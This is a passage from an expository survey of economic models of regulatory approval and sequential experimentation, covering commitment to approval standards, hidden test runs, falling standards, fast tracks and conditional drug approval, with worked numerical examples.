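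This result counts a dollar of company profit the same as a dollar of benefit to patients. Under informer authority, the whole 0.43 goes to the applicant and the approver gets nothing. A regulator that cared only about patients would always prefer to commit. The advantage of commitment over no commitment is less open to dispute, because both sides gain from it. The approver could always promise the standard it would have applied anyway, and the applicant benefits because the standard the approver commits to is lower.

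The price of an approved drug also affects which arrangement is best. If patients pay the company a fixed price, the payment is only a transfer, but the approver counts it as a cost and becomes more reluctant to approve. Henry and Ottaviani find that above a certain price, informer authority is better overall. If the company can name its price when it requests approval, it can capture all of the patients' benefit. Its interests then coincide with society's, and all three arrangements do equally well. If the approver names the price at that stage, it leaves the company nothing, so the company never does the research.

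A regulator might also care about the expense of research and the burden on trial patients. It may then commit to a stricter standard than it would otherwise apply, to discourage companies from running expensive trials of unpromising drugs. It may even set the standard so high that research never starts. Henry and Ottaviani compare this to FDA's power to stop a company from beginning human trials. Of the 1,410 applications in 2013, FDA put 8.9% on hold and later allowed about half of those to proceed. They also cite a 2017 report that about 1,000 trials of cancer immunotherapies were under way and struggling to find patients, as a sign that companies can test too much.

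### Does the applicant need to commit or to blur its results?

Being able to commit in advance helps the approver but not the applicant. *The Wald Problem and the Relation of Sequential Sampling and Ex-Ante Information* (Morris and Strack, 2019) explains why the applicant does not benefit. The stopping rule the applicant would most like to commit to sets an upper and a lower limit for the belief. The applicant would follow this rule even without commitment, because it wants to continue while the belief is between the limits and stop once the belief reaches either one.

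They also show how much an applicant could achieve by stopping alone. If there are only two possible qualities and evidence arrives continuously, the right stopping rule can produce any distribution of final beliefs whose average equals the prior. The expected research time depends only on those final beliefs. It is proportional to the average increase, from the prior to the final belief, in

L(*q*) = (2*q* − 1) × ln(*q*/(1 − *q*))

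In the running example, each test raises the average of L by exactly (ln 3)/2. An applicant that stops at leads of 1 and −2 therefore needs as many tests on average (24/13, or about 1.8) as one that stops at 2 and −1, because the two sets of final beliefs are mirror images. L grows without limit as *q* approaches 0 or 1, so reaching certainty would take infinitely many tests on average. An applicant that pays for its tests therefore always has a quitting point.

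An applicant might also publish vague summaries instead of full results. In *Best Garbling is No Garbling*, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2025) let the applicant choose how much to reveal at each moment as well as when to stop. Delay is costly, and each additional month costs at least as much as the one before. They prove that the applicant can do no better than to reveal everything and choose only when to stop. Vague reports make the time to a decision longer or less predictable, and with these costs the applicant dislikes both.

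The proof requires that the public never learns faster than it would under full disclosure, though reports may fall behind the evidence and catch up later. Urgun and Whitmeyer construct a case without this condition in which the applicant does better by being vague. The applicant stays silent until a fixed date and then reveals only whether the evidence so far favors approval. If it does, the approver believes the product is good with probability 2/3, which is slightly above the cutoff for approval. Barely favorable evidence now counts as much as strongly favorable evidence, so the applicant can win approval half the time. With open results, fewer than half of products would have reached the cutoff by that date, and a steep cost of delay makes continuing unattractive. A company with a hard deadline might therefore prefer to report only whether its trial succeeded.

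### An approver with other sources of information

Brocas and Carrillo assumed that evidence was free in *Influence through ignorance* (2007), which came before Henry and Ottaviani's paper. Their main example is the chair of a hiring committee, who can keep a discussion going or call a vote. The chair hears the same arguments as everyone else and has no private information, but still influences the outcome by calling the vote at a favorable moment.

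They then let the approver pay to learn a product's true quality. Suppose this costs 0.3 in the running example. At a belief of 3/4, the approver would investigate, because investigating is worth 3/4 − 0.3 = 0.45 and approving is worth 0. Approving becomes as good as investigating only at a belief of 9/10, where both are worth 0.6. If the applicant's own tests are free, it does best to continue testing to a lead of 2, which wins approval for 5/9 of products. If it left the approver to investigate, only the good half would be approved. The approver thus gains 1/3 without ever paying for an investigation. A regulator can therefore benefit from being able to run its own tests even if it rarely does so.

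Competition between sources of information has a similar effect. According to a University of Southern California news release, Brocas and Carrillo found that each source releases more information when it has rivals, and that its influence shrinks and can disappear.

Following the evidence may also take the approver's time and money. In *Keeping the Listener Engaged* (2020), both sides incur costs while the applicant tests, and the approver can stop listening and decide at any time. An approver that expected to end up at its break-even belief would have no reason to listen, so the applicant has to offer it something more. This makes the outcome harder to predict. According to Urgun and Whitmeyer's summary, when the costs become very small, some equilibria are close to the applicant's ideal and others are close to full revelation.

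### How much depends on the assumptions

Henry and Ottaviani assume that both sides start with the same information, but a company often knows more about its product than the regulator does, from laboratory work or earlier studies. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (2024) models an applicant who has such knowledge and chooses how informative a public test to run. All applicants except the one with the least favorable information choose more informative tests than they would if the approver knew what they know. They do this to deter applicants with less favorable information from imitating them. The approver learns more as a result, so the applicant's private knowledge does not have to hurt the approver as long as the test is public.

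Approval is also final in the model, whereas regulators can withdraw a drug. If the approver in the running example could catch a bad product early enough to lose 1 instead of 3, its break-even belief would fall from 3/4 to 1/2. This equals the prior, so an applicant that may ask only once would get approval without running any tests. Being able to reverse a decision reduces the loss from a mistaken approval, but it also weakens the applicant's reason to produce evidence beforehand.

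The assumption that the applicant gains equally from good and bad products fits a company that faces little liability. In a 2014 draft of their paper, Henry and Ottaviani instead assumed that the applicant loses something when a bad product is approved, and allowed research to be costly for the approver too. In that version, the applicant may test unpromising products for longer than the approver would like. The approver may then want to commit to a standard that discourages research or, if the prior is low, prevents it. The finding that a committed approver should be lenient therefore depends on the approver bearing none of the cost of research.

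The draft also relaxes the assumption that reports are truthful. The applicant can exaggerate its evidence, but it expects a penalty that grows with the exaggeration if the product turns out to be bad. In equilibrium, it always exaggerates. The approver knows the applicant's incentives and the range of beliefs in which the applicant keeps testing, so it can work out the size of the exaggeration and correct for it. The approver even benefits, because the expected penalty makes research less attractive and the applicant gives up sooner on weak products.

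## Equilibrium models in which the applicant can hide runs

Suppose the applicant in the running example runs the test three times in secret and shows the approver one pass. An approver that assumes the test was run only once believes the product is good with probability 3/4 and approves. But a good product passes at least one of three runs with probability 1 − (1/4)³ = 63/64, and a bad one does so with probability 1 − (3/4)³ = 37/64. The probability that the product is good is therefore 63/(63 + 37) = 0.63, and approving is worth 4 × 0.63 − 3 = −0.48 on average. With five secret runs the probability falls to 0.57, and with ten it falls to 0.51, barely above the prior.

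An approver that expects this will refuse a single pass. The refusal also hurts honest applicants who ran the test once, because the approver cannot tell them apart from those who hid runs. If nine applicants in ten are honest and the tenth runs the test three times, the approver's belief after a pass is 0.73. That is below 3/4, so the approver rejects everyone. Honest applicants would benefit from a way to prove that they left nothing out. Without one, the approver can ask for stronger evidence.

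### Proving that nothing is missing

Henry and Ottaviani noted that hiding results is pointless if the approver knows how much testing took place. If the approver knows there were three runs, it counts any missing result as a failure and approves only when it sees at least two passes.

Sometimes the approver can work out the number of runs without observing it. *Strategic Private Experimentation* (Felgenhauer and Schulte, 2014) describes a 2009 model by Emeric Henry in which the applicant decides at the outset how much research to do. The approver can calculate how much research is best for the applicant and treats any missing result as unfavorable, so the applicant reveals everything.

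Henry's argument fails if the applicant can decide after each run whether to stop. As Felgenhauer and Schulte point out, the approver can then predict the applicant's plan but not how many runs the plan took. An applicant that planned to stop at its first passing result might have needed one run or nine.

A known upper limit on the number of runs solves this problem. Dai and colleagues show that if the approver knows the applicant can run at most *t* further tests, the applicant can run all *t* and disclose every result. The extra tests can be blank, revealing nothing about the product, because their only purpose is to use up runs the applicant could otherwise hide. An approver could create such a limit, for instance by controlling the test and allowing a fixed number of runs.

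Lou (2023), in *Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure*, studies a weaker safeguard, under which an applicant that shows one result must also show all the earlier ones. The applicant can then hide only the results that came after the last one it shows. This is enough in the running example, because an applicant with two failures followed by a pass can no longer show the pass alone, and the full record has a lead of −1. If the record it shows ends when passes first exceed failures by one, the approver's belief is 3/4 whether or not the applicant kept testing.

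Cutting a record short still matters when even better results would bring the applicant a larger reward, because the applicant may then keep testing in secret after a good result and report the later tests only if they help. Lou shows that the applicant's planning of a sequence of private tests can be restated as choosing a single test.

### Asking for more passes

If the applicant cannot prove that its record is complete, the approver can require several passes. Felgenhauer and Schulte analyze an applicant that pays for each run, decides after each result whether to continue, and shows only the passes. Their model has equal prior odds and a test of fixed accuracy, so the running example fits it exactly.

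Suppose each run costs 0.2. If one pass were enough for approval, the applicant would never give up. Even a product that is almost certainly bad passes one run in four, so another run is worth at least 0.25 to the applicant. Every product would eventually pass, so the approver would learn nothing from a pass.

Now suppose the approver requires two passes. If the first run fails, the applicant still needs two passes, which are too expensive to pursue, so it quits. If the first run passes, the applicant needs only one more and keeps testing until it gets it. The second pass is therefore certain and adds no information. But requiring it makes the applicant quit after an initial failure, so the two passes are as convincing as a single public one, and the approver's belief is 3/4.

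The applicant would be better off if it could not hide runs. With public results, it would run the test once, win approval half the time and gain 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 on average. With hidden runs, it still wins approval half the time, but it runs the test twice on average and gains only 0.5 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.1. The approver's average gain is zero in both cases.

When runs cost less, the approver has to require more passes. In the next table, each run costs 0.1 and the applicant continues when it is indifferent, as Felgenhauer and Schulte assume. The last two columns show the average gains for each number of passes the approver might accept.

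| Passes required | Good products that get them | Bad products that get them | Approver's correct belief | Applicant's gain | Approver's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.47 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 98% | 58% | 0.63 | 0.24 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 75% | 17% | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 70% | 8% | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.23 |
| 6 | Never starts | Never starts | – | 0 | 0 |

Only a requirement of four or five passes can work. If the approver required three, the applicant would quit only after failing the first three runs, so three passes would be no more convincing than the one pass at the start of this section. Requiring five passes is worth about as much to the approver as requiring a public lead of 2 was in the previous section, but the applicant's gain falls from 0.20 to 0.03 because it has to run many more tests.

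Felgenhauer and Schulte prove that the required number of passes rises or stays the same when the applicant has more to gain or when runs become cheaper. At a cost of 0.01, the applicant in the running example would never give up if the approver required 25 passes or fewer, so even 25 passes would leave the belief at 1/2. If runs are free, no number of passes is convincing. An AI developer that can rerun an automated test for very little may be close to this situation, unless something else limits the number of runs.

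The same evidence can therefore deserve different weight depending on who presents it. In Felgenhauer and Schulte's example, a small group of environmentalists may persuade a policymaker with findings that would not be enough coming from a large company, which would have searched harder for them. They suggest that the same logic applies to academic journals, where editors may have had to ask for more supporting checks as computing made it easier to try many analyses. In the economics journal *Econometrica*, the appendix grew from about 6% of the average article in 1985 to 21% in 2009, while the average article grew from 19 pages to 37. Other changes in the field could also explain this growth.

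A limit on how much evidence the approver will read can make persuasion impossible. If the approver needs 26 passes but has time to check only ten, it has to reject everyone. There is also always an equilibrium in which the approver never approves. The approver assumes that the applicant hides a failure for every pass it shows, and the applicant knows this and runs no tests.

### Asking for a stronger test

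An applicant may be able to choose a more demanding test instead of repeating a weak one. In *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017) let the applicant design each private test based on earlier results. They find that the applicant wins approval less often than with public tests, but the approver gets better information.

To see why, suppose the applicant in the running example designs a test that costs 0.1 per run and passes every good product and a share *f* of bad ones. After a failure the applicant knows its product is bad, but another run would still win approval with probability *f*, so it gives up only if *f* is no more than 0.1. The approver therefore accepts a pass only from a test that passes at most one bad product in ten. At that limit, a pass raises its belief that the product is good to 1/1.1 = 0.91. It approves 55% of products, compared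 with the two thirds that the applicant could get approved if it had to make its testing public.

The approver now benefits when the applicant has more to gain from approval. If approval were worth 2 to the applicant instead of 1, the test could pass only one bad product in twenty, and false approvals would be even rarer. But if the test's accuracy is fixed, an applicant with too much to gain may be unable to persuade the approver at all, particularly if it can submit only a limited number of passes.

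A more demanding test makes secret reruns less useful, but it may encourage fraud by making a surprising result harder to find honestly. *The Face Value of Arguments with and without Manipulation* (Felgenhauer and Xu, 2020) models this incentive with an applicant that can either find such a result through private testing or fabricate one. The other models in this section exclude fabrication by assuming that every disclosed result is genuine.

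### When the number of runs is random

Arieli and Stewart consider an applicant whose tests cost nothing but are limited in number by factors outside its control, such as how many patients it can recruit. Only the applicant knows how many tests it can run. It designs the tests, runs them privately and chooses which results to show.

Suppose that half of applicants can run one test, a quarter can run two, an eighth can run three, and so on, for an average of two. In the best design with full commitment, every good product passes and so does one third of the bad ones. If the applicant secretly repeated that test, more than a third of bad products would pass at least once, and the approver's belief that a passing product is good would fall below 3/4. The applicant therefore needs a test that passes fewer bad products in a single run, so that exactly one third of them pass at least once across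 all runs.

If a bad product fails each run with probability *t*, the probability that it fails all of them is

G(*t*) = *t*/2 + *t*²/4 + *t*³/8 + … = *t*/(2 − *t*)

This must equal 2/3, which gives *t* = 4/5. The test should therefore pass all good products and one fifth of the bad ones. After a pass, an approver that believed there had been only one run would put the probability that the product is good at 1/(1 + 1/5) = 5/6. An approver that allows for hidden runs knows that a third of bad products end up with a pass, so it puts the probability at 3/4 and approves.

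The test must be stricter when applicants are expected to run more tests. If they can run *m* tests on average, with the same kind of distribution, the test may pass at most one in 2*m* + 1 bad products. For an average of ten runs, that limit is one in 21, and a pass taken at face value must support a belief of about 0.95. The approver rejects results from any other test, so the applicant cannot gain by switching to a weaker one.

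The applicant still wins approval for two thirds of products, as if it had committed to a public test. Arieli and Stewart prove that this holds generally under two conditions. The applicant can always run at least one test, and the approver has some response to unexpected evidence that the applicant likes no better than the outcomes of the best design. Rejection is such a response for any applicant that wants approval regardless of quality. The theorem also covers more complicated preferences and applicants that see each result before choosing the next test.

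The applicant benefits greatly from being free to choose the test. If it had only the running example's original test and the same random number of runs, one displayed pass would raise the belief that the product is good to only 0.68, which is too low for approval. Two passes would raise it to 0.82, but only 37% of good products and 8% of bad ones would get them. The applicant would then win approval for 22% of products, compared with 67% when it can choose the test.

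The condition that everyone can run at least one test also matters. The approver must reject an applicant that can run none, because if it approved empty submissions, every applicant would submit nothing. But some of the applicants that cannot test have good products, all of which the best design would approve. If one applicant in ten cannot test, at most 90% of good products win approval, and the approved share cannot exceed 60%. In general, Arieli and Stewart show that the full-commitment payoff remains possible only if, for every quality of product, the probability of having no runs is no greater than the best design's rejection rate. In the running example that rate is zero for good products.

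### Private follow-ups to a public test

Dai and colleagues reach a less favorable conclusion for the applicant. In their model, the applicant first runs a public test, like a registered drug trial, and can then run further tests in private, the number of which only it knows. They show that the option to test in private can leave the applicant worse off in every equilibrium than it would be under full commitment.

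The running example does not show this loss, because its approver can only approve or reject, and further testing after the best public test cannot help the applicant. The same is true of Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of a prosecutor and a judge.

The loss can appear when there is an intermediate decision. Suppose the approver can reject a drug, approve it for restricted use or approve it for general use, and these decisions are worth 0, 2 and 3 to the applicant. The approver initially believes the drug has a 1/4 probability of being good, and requires a probability of at least 1/3 for restricted use and 2/3 for general use. The best public test for the applicant would pass every good drug and two thirds of the bad ones. Three quarters of drugs would pass, each drug that passed would have a probability of exactly 1/3 of being good, and the applicant would gain 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 on average.

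But after a pass, an applicant that can run another test has a reason to find out whether its drug is good. If it is, the applicant shows the proof and gets approval for general use. If it is bad, the applicant says nothing and hopes to keep the restricted approval. Suppose half of applicants can run this test. When the approver sees no follow-up result, its belief that the drug is good falls from 1/3 to 1/5, because half of the good drugs that passed would have come with proof. It therefore rejects the drug. An applicant that could not run a follow-up loses its restricted approval because the approver suspects it of hiding a bad result.

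Dai and colleagues give a formula for the applicant's highest possible payoff in cases like this. With these numbers, the payoff is about 1.31, compared with 1.5 under full commitment and 0.75 if the applicant revealed every drug's true quality. The loss relative to full commitment is a quarter of the difference between those two benchmarks, and with other numbers it can be almost the whole difference.

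They call a belief credible if the applicant could not gain by revealing the true quality, whichever of the still-possible qualities it is. Here a belief of 1/3 is not credible, because proof that the drug is good would raise the applicant's payoff from 2 to 3. When a higher belief always leads to a decision the applicant likes better, as it does here, the applicant can obtain its commitment payoff regardless of the approver's uncertainty only if every belief that the best public test can lead to is credible.

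The proof compares applicants with different capacities. An applicant that can run one more test than another can copy the other's strategy, use the extra run to learn the truth and disclose it only when that helps. Its payoff must therefore be higher by at least a certain amount. If the applicant did nearly as well as it would with commitment, and there were many possible capacities, these differences would add up to more than the highest payoff available, which is a contradiction. The proof requires the approver to be uncertain enough about the applicant's capacity. If the approver is almost sure how many follow-ups are possible, some equilibrium brings the applicant close to its commitment payoff.

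### Why the two results differ

Arieli and Stewart's original theorem also applies to the three-decision example, and it implies that the applicant loses nothing. The disagreement comes from what the approver may believe after an unexpected disclosure. Arieli and Stewart use a weak notion of equilibrium that allows any belief. Even if the applicant produces conclusive proof that the drug is good, the approver may decide that the drug is bad and reject it. The applicant then has no use for the proof and does not look for it.

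Dai and colleagues require the approver to rule out whatever conclusive evidence rules out. The applicant is then tempted to search for such evidence, and the equilibrium no longer holds. Whether the first test is public matters much less. Most of their results hold without a public test, as long as the applicant can run at least one private test.

The requirement to believe conclusive proof is hard to object to, but few real tests are conclusive. Arieli and Stewart note that the requirement would change nothing if every test had to leave at least a small probability on each possible quality. The approver could then suspect that an applicant with a surprisingly strong result had hidden an even stronger one pointing the other way. This suspicion is more plausible if the company might have run hundreds of tests than if it could have run only two.

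Arieli and Stewart add the requirement in their November 2026 revision and find that their result still holds if the approver can punish unexpected evidence while respecting what that evidence proves. For an applicant that wants approval regardless of quality, this condition is the same as Dai and colleagues' condition that the beliefs be credible. In both papers, therefore, the applicant in the running example can win approval for two thirds of products despite hiding runs.

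The applicant can also do worse, because both theorems concern the equilibrium that is best for the applicant. Dai and colleagues show that if the number of secret tests has no upper limit, another equilibrium exists in which the applicant publicly reveals the truth at the start. The approver assumes the worst about anything the evidence leaves open, since the applicant could always have hidden one more result. In the running example, the approver would then approve only the good half of products and gain 1/2 on average, as much as from a perfect test. Small costs for running or disclosing tests do not eliminate either equilibrium. Dai and colleagues also found that the usual criteria for choosing between equilibria in disclosure games give little guidance about which one to expect.

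## Approval standards that change as evidence accumulates

An approver that commits to a fixed standard gets nothing from a product once the applicant gives up on it. Suppose that in the running example each test costs the applicant 0.08, everyone sees the results, and the approver requires a lead of 5 (five more passes than failures). The applicant quits as soon as failures exceed passes by one. The product still has a one in four chance of being good at that point, but a lead of 5 is too far off to justify paying for more tests.

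The applicant would continue if the approver now required a lead of only 2. The approver gains from making this offer, because at a lead of 2 it believes the product is good with probability 9/10, and the alternative is no product.

| Lead the approver requires | Good products approved | Bad products approved | Applicant's average gain | Approver's average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 90% | 10% | 0.24 | 0.30 |
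| 5 throughout | 67% | 0.3% | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 5, falling to 2 if the lead ever reaches −1 | 89% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.40 |

A lead of 5 is the best fixed standard for the approver, because the applicant never starts testing if the approver requires 6. The falling standard approves almost as many good products as a fixed lead of 2, and far fewer bad ones.

### McClellan's rule

McClellan (2022), in *Experimentation and Approval Mechanisms*, derived the best approval rule when evidence arrives continuously and in public. The approver can commit to any rule but cannot pay the applicant, who can quit at any time. A fixed standard is not best in this setting because the applicant can quit midway. If the applicant could refuse only at the outset, a fixed standard would be best, and the approver would set it low enough to make testing worthwhile for the applicant.

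McClellan starts from the fact that a higher fixed standard makes the applicant quit sooner, and turns this relationship around. For each level of evidence *m*, he finds the highest fixed standard, B(*m*), that an applicant at *m* would still put up with. If *m* is the lowest level the evidence has reached so far, the best approval standard is

standard = the smaller of B₁ and B(*m*)

where B₁ is the standard at the start. The approver keeps B₁ for as long as the applicant is willing to continue. Once the evidence falls so low that the applicant would quit, the approver lowers the standard just enough to keep it testing, and does so again at each new low. It never raises the standard again, even if the evidence recovers. There is also a fixed lower limit, at which keeping the applicant going would cost the approver more than the research is worth, so it lets the applicant quit.

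In the running example, B is 5 at a lead of 0 and 2 at a lead of −1. At a lead of −2, B is 0, which is below the break-even lead of 1, so testing ends there.

The next table applies the rule to one product, with made-up numbers. B₁ is 10, the applicant would quit at −4 if the standard stayed at 10, and the lower limit is −8.

| Evidence now | Lowest so far | Approval standard | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
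| 0 | 0 | 10 | Testing starts |
| −3 | −3 | 10 | The applicant is still willing to continue |
| −5 | −5 | 8 | The approver has been lowering the standard since the evidence passed −4 |
| 6 | −5 | 8 | The evidence recovers, but the standard stays at 8 |
| −6 | −6 | 7 | A new low brings another reduction |
| 7 | −6 | 7 | The approver approves |

McClellan shows that, to keep the applicant going, the approver does better to change the standard as little and as late as possible than to cut it deeply for a while and then restore it. The applicant is most pessimistic when the evidence reaches a new low, so it needs a concession only then. To prove this, McClellan first requires only that the applicant not want to quit at a finite list of evidence levels. Under this requirement, the best standard is constant between adjacent levels. He then makes the list finer and finer.

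The whole schedule is the same for every prior when it is measured in beliefs, whereas Henry and Ottaviani's fixed standard was stricter for products that looked promising from the start.

### Long searches and false approvals

Under a fixed standard, an approved product is equally likely to be bad however long the testing took, but under McClellan's rule it is more likely to be bad if the standard had fallen by the time of approval. In the running example, one in 244 products approved at a lead of 5 is bad, compared with one in ten approved at a lead of 2. McClellan therefore expects more false approvals among products approved after long testing.

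The approval standard depends on how bad the test results were at their worst, and time is only a rough guide to that. In the running example, an applicant that fails one test and then passes three is approved after the fourth, while an applicant that passes all four is not. The rule is safe only if nobody can deliberately produce a bad result, because an applicant able to fail its first test on purpose would more than double its expected gain.

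The precautions in earlier sections deal with evidence that looks stronger than it is because the approver ignores earlier results or cannot see them. Pocock's cutoffs become stricter as the number of looks increases, and an approver that suspects hidden runs asks for more passes. McClellan's approver does not need these precautions, even though it lowers its standard after a long search, because it counts every failure against the product and the applicant has to make up for each one. An extra penalty for long testing would only make the applicant quit sooner.

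Drug companies often run another trial after a failed one and win approval if it succeeds. McClellan interprets this as a falling approval standard. With the made-up numbers above, suppose a first trial succeeds if the evidence rises to 10 and fails if it drops to −4. If the second trial must also show a rise of 10, the total needed is only 6, because the evidence starts at −4. A regulator that allows another attempt on the same terms has lowered its standard. But a regulator that carelessly ignored the failed trial would do the same, so the practice is weak evidence that regulators follow the optimal rule.

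McClellan's other example is Alzheimer's disease. After many drugs had failed, FDA proposed in 2018 to drop one of its criteria for a successful trial, and press reports at the time predicted that this would encourage companies to run new trials. Those failures involved different drugs from different companies, whereas McClellan's rule concerns a single product. An earlier version of the paper extended the argument to two applicants whose products tend to be good or bad together.

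### A fast track for confident applicants

McClellan also considers an applicant whose private information makes it either confident or doubtful about its product. The approver would like to set a lower standard for the confident applicant, but then the doubtful one would claim to be confident too.

The approver can respond by offering a choice between the falling standard described above and, under some conditions, a fast track. The fast track has a low initial standard that stays in place unless the evidence drops to a set failure level. If that happens, the fast track expires and the standard jumps up, but the approver doesn't reject the product. The standard then drifts down as the evidence reaches new lows.

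Suppose the fast track in the running example grants approval at a lead of 2 and expires at −1. It then expires for 4/13 of good products and 12/13 of bad ones. An applicant that is 90% sure its product is good expects the fast track to expire with probability 0.37, compared with 0.77 for an applicant that is only 25% sure. The threat of a higher standard after expiry is therefore a much stronger deterrent to an applicant that only pretends to be confident.

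At expiry, McClellan's approver raises the standard just far enough that a pretender would quit. For the pretender this is as bad as rejection, but a confident applicant can keep testing. Rejecting the product would also deter pretenders, but it would lose good products that had bad luck.

The fast track is not always the best policy, because a doubtful applicant needs a more lenient standard to keep testing. For some costs and beliefs, the best policy holds the confident applicant to the higher standard throughout.

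Private information also changes who should pay for trials. If applicants have none, the approver always prefers testing to be cheap for them, but if some privately expect to fail, expensive testing can help the approver by deterring them. McClellan gives this deterrent effect as a reason to make drug companies fund their own trials.

FDA has had expedited programs since 1988. According to McClellan, companies apply before their clinical trials begin, face a lower standard of evidence, and can be removed from the program if the results are disappointing. The resemblance is only partial, because FDA selects drugs based on whether they treat serious conditions with unmet needs, not on how confident their makers are.

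Some approvers can't promise to relax their standard. Wittbrodt and Yoder (2025), in *Delegating Experiments*, show that such an approver can still learn what the applicant knows by offering a menu of permitted experiments and seeing which one the applicant picks.

### Paying part of the cost

An approver with money to spend could keep the standard fixed and make testing cheaper for the developer. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) models a developer that runs up to a fixed number of trials in sequence. After each trial, the approver either approves the product or asks for more evidence. The approver uses e-values, which keep the false approval rate below 5% no matter when the developer stops. If the approver approves the product, it refunds a fixed share of the developer's total spending on trials.

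Before each trial, the developer chooses how many patients to enroll or quits. Its best plan depends on the successes and failures so far, the money already spent and the number of trials left. Dynamic programming finds the plan by starting with the last possible trial and working backward. If *V* is the value of the current position, then

*V* = the larger of 0 (quit) and the maximum over *n* of [−cost of *n* patients + average *V* after the trial]

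On approval, *V* equals the value of future sales plus the refund. For a given number of successes, the developer quits once failures exceed a certain limit.

A slightly larger refund usually doesn't change the developer's plan, so it only costs the approver money. The approver therefore needs to check only the refund levels at which the plan changes. The main simulation had 49 ranges to compare.

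That simulation modeled a new antibiotic, with cost and sales figures from published estimates. Each trial cost $48.9 million plus $66,000 per patient, and the developer could run four trials of up to 200 patients each. At full size, the four trials would cost $248 million, more than the drug's $240 million in sales. The drug worked in 65% of patients, above the required 50%, but the developer began with no idea of the true rate. Society gained $2 billion from approval.

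The best refund was 10.8% of the trial costs. Compared with no refund, it raised the social gain by about 5.5% and made the developer about 22% less likely to quit. Artola Velasco and colleagues emphasize a larger gain of more than 35%, but that compares their protocol with a single trial of up to 800 patients that also received the best possible refund. Most of the improvement thus came from letting the developer proceed in stages.

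The measure of social gain also favors approval, because it counts the same benefit for every approved drug, whether or not the drug works, and subtracts only the refund. The approver in the running example, which loses 3 from each false approval, would gain less from any policy that kept doubtful developers testing. The simulated antibiotic was effective, so the 35% does not include any harm from bad drugs.

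### Approving first and withdrawing later

A regulator can also reward further testing by letting the company sell the drug in the meantime. FDA does this through accelerated approval, which is based on preliminary evidence and requires the company to run a larger confirmatory trial to keep the drug on the market.

Xu, Lopomo and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional and Lenient Drug Approvals*, ask how a regulator should use this power when only the company knows what the confirmatory trial will cost. The regulator can let the company sell to some or all of the market during the trial. It can also be lenient, meaning it promises final approval to a drug that it would rather reject once it sees the result. If the trial is cheap enough that the company will run it anyway, the regulator shouldn't be lenient, and it should grant conditional approval only when early sales are worthwhile in themselves.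 If the trial may be too expensive, the regulator makes a single offer that combines early sales with leniency, and the company accepts if its costs are low enough.

Xu and colleagues estimated the value of leniency and conditional approval for a drug expected, before its confirmatory trial, to leave patients worse off on average. The regulator's expected gain was $187 million with neither tool, $231 million with leniency alone, and $270 million with conditional approval, whether or not leniency was added. They multiplied the $83 million difference between conditional approval and neither tool by 79 drugs to get a benefit of more than $6 billion per decade. This calculation assumes every drug resembles their example, but the benefit depends heavily on how promising a drug looks at the start.

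If a policy of conditional approval is working, some approvals will end in withdrawal. FDA withdrew 22% of the drugs it had conditionally approved between 2013 and 2017, which Xu and colleagues calculate is about the right rate for drugs with an expected value of zero. But some final approvals seem lenient. Of 46 cancer uses that moved from conditional to final approval, nine had no statistically significant evidence of benefit in the medical literature.

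In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2022) compare withdrawing a bad product after approval with making the company pay for the harm. In their model, evidence keeps arriving once the product is on sale, and the company earns the same profit from good and bad products unless it is liable for harm. The best policy depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company.

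If the company captures nearly all of the benefit, it is too eager to keep testing poor products, since it gains from success and doesn't bear the harm. Liability corrects this, and the regulator can then set its approval and withdrawal standards where society would want them. If most of the benefit goes to others, as with a vaccine, the company gives up testing too early. Henry and colleagues find that the regulator should then remove liability and be lenient about both approval and withdrawal. Governments did something similar during the COVID-19 pandemic by speeding up vaccine approval and protecting manufacturers from lawsuits.

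Liability and withdrawal affect early testing differently, even if they remove a product from the market at the same level of belief about its quality. A liable company pays for every month that a bad product is on sale, so it expects to earn less from approval and does less testing to win it.

Reversing an approval can be expensive, for example after two companies have merged. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2024) therefore examines when a regulator should promise not to reopen its decision.

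### Can the approver keep a lenient promise?

All of these policies rely on promises that the approver may later regret. In the running example, if the lead falls to −1 and recovers to 2, the approver has promised to approve, which is worth 0.60 to it. If it broke the promise and demanded a lead of 5 after all, the applicant would keep testing, and the approver could expect 0.86. But an applicant that expected the approver to break its promise would have quit at −1.

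McClellan replies that FDA deals with drug companies repeatedly. If it breaks a promise, companies can stop trusting it when they develop their next drugs. In the running example, the approver gains 0.26 once by breaking its promise. If later applicants then trust it only to apply a fixed lead of 5, it loses 0.07 on each, so it does better by keeping the promise if it cares about at least four future applicants. If they stop testing altogether, it loses 0.40 on each, so caring about one is enough.

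He also shows that the falling standard can hold without commitment, provided the applicant can pause its testing and restart. When the evidence reaches the promised standard, the applicant stops. The approver then approves, because it expects no further evidence and would gain nothing by waiting. If the approver does wait, the applicant still expects approval at any moment and sees no point in paying for another test. This is only one possible equilibrium, and the two sides may not settle on it. McClellan notes that the equilibrium has a fixed standard instead in models where quitting is final, including Henry and Ottaviani's.

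The argument works because the falling standard never drops below the approver's break-even belief, so approving is always better than ending up with nothing. The menu with a fast track and the leniency that Xu and colleagues recommend may each require approval below that level. An approver that had not committed in advance would then refuse.

In appealing to repeated dealing, McClellan also assumes that an agency that makes a promise will have the same priorities when it has to keep it. FDA's handling of uniQure's gene therapy for Huntington's disease shows how quickly those priorities can change. In June 2026 FDA agreed to consider an application for accelerated approval based on three years of data from an early-stage trial. Boggs, in *Flexibility restored?*, called the decision "another about-face" by the agency on this therapy. Bell (2026), in *UniQure to file gene therapy for approval,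 reflecting major shifts at FDA*, linked it to the departure of two senior officials, Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad. FDA has since accepted the application and aims to decide by May 1, 2027, according to HDBuzz's *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD*.

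## Hypothesis tests as a way to deter weak applicants

McClellan argued that making drug companies pay for their own trials can discourage those that privately expect to fail. *An economic theory of statistical testing* (Tetenov, 2016) builds a theory of approval around this effect. In the model, the applicant knows whether its product is good, but the approver does not. The approver's cutoff then determines which applicants find a trial worth paying for.

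### The condition for deterrence

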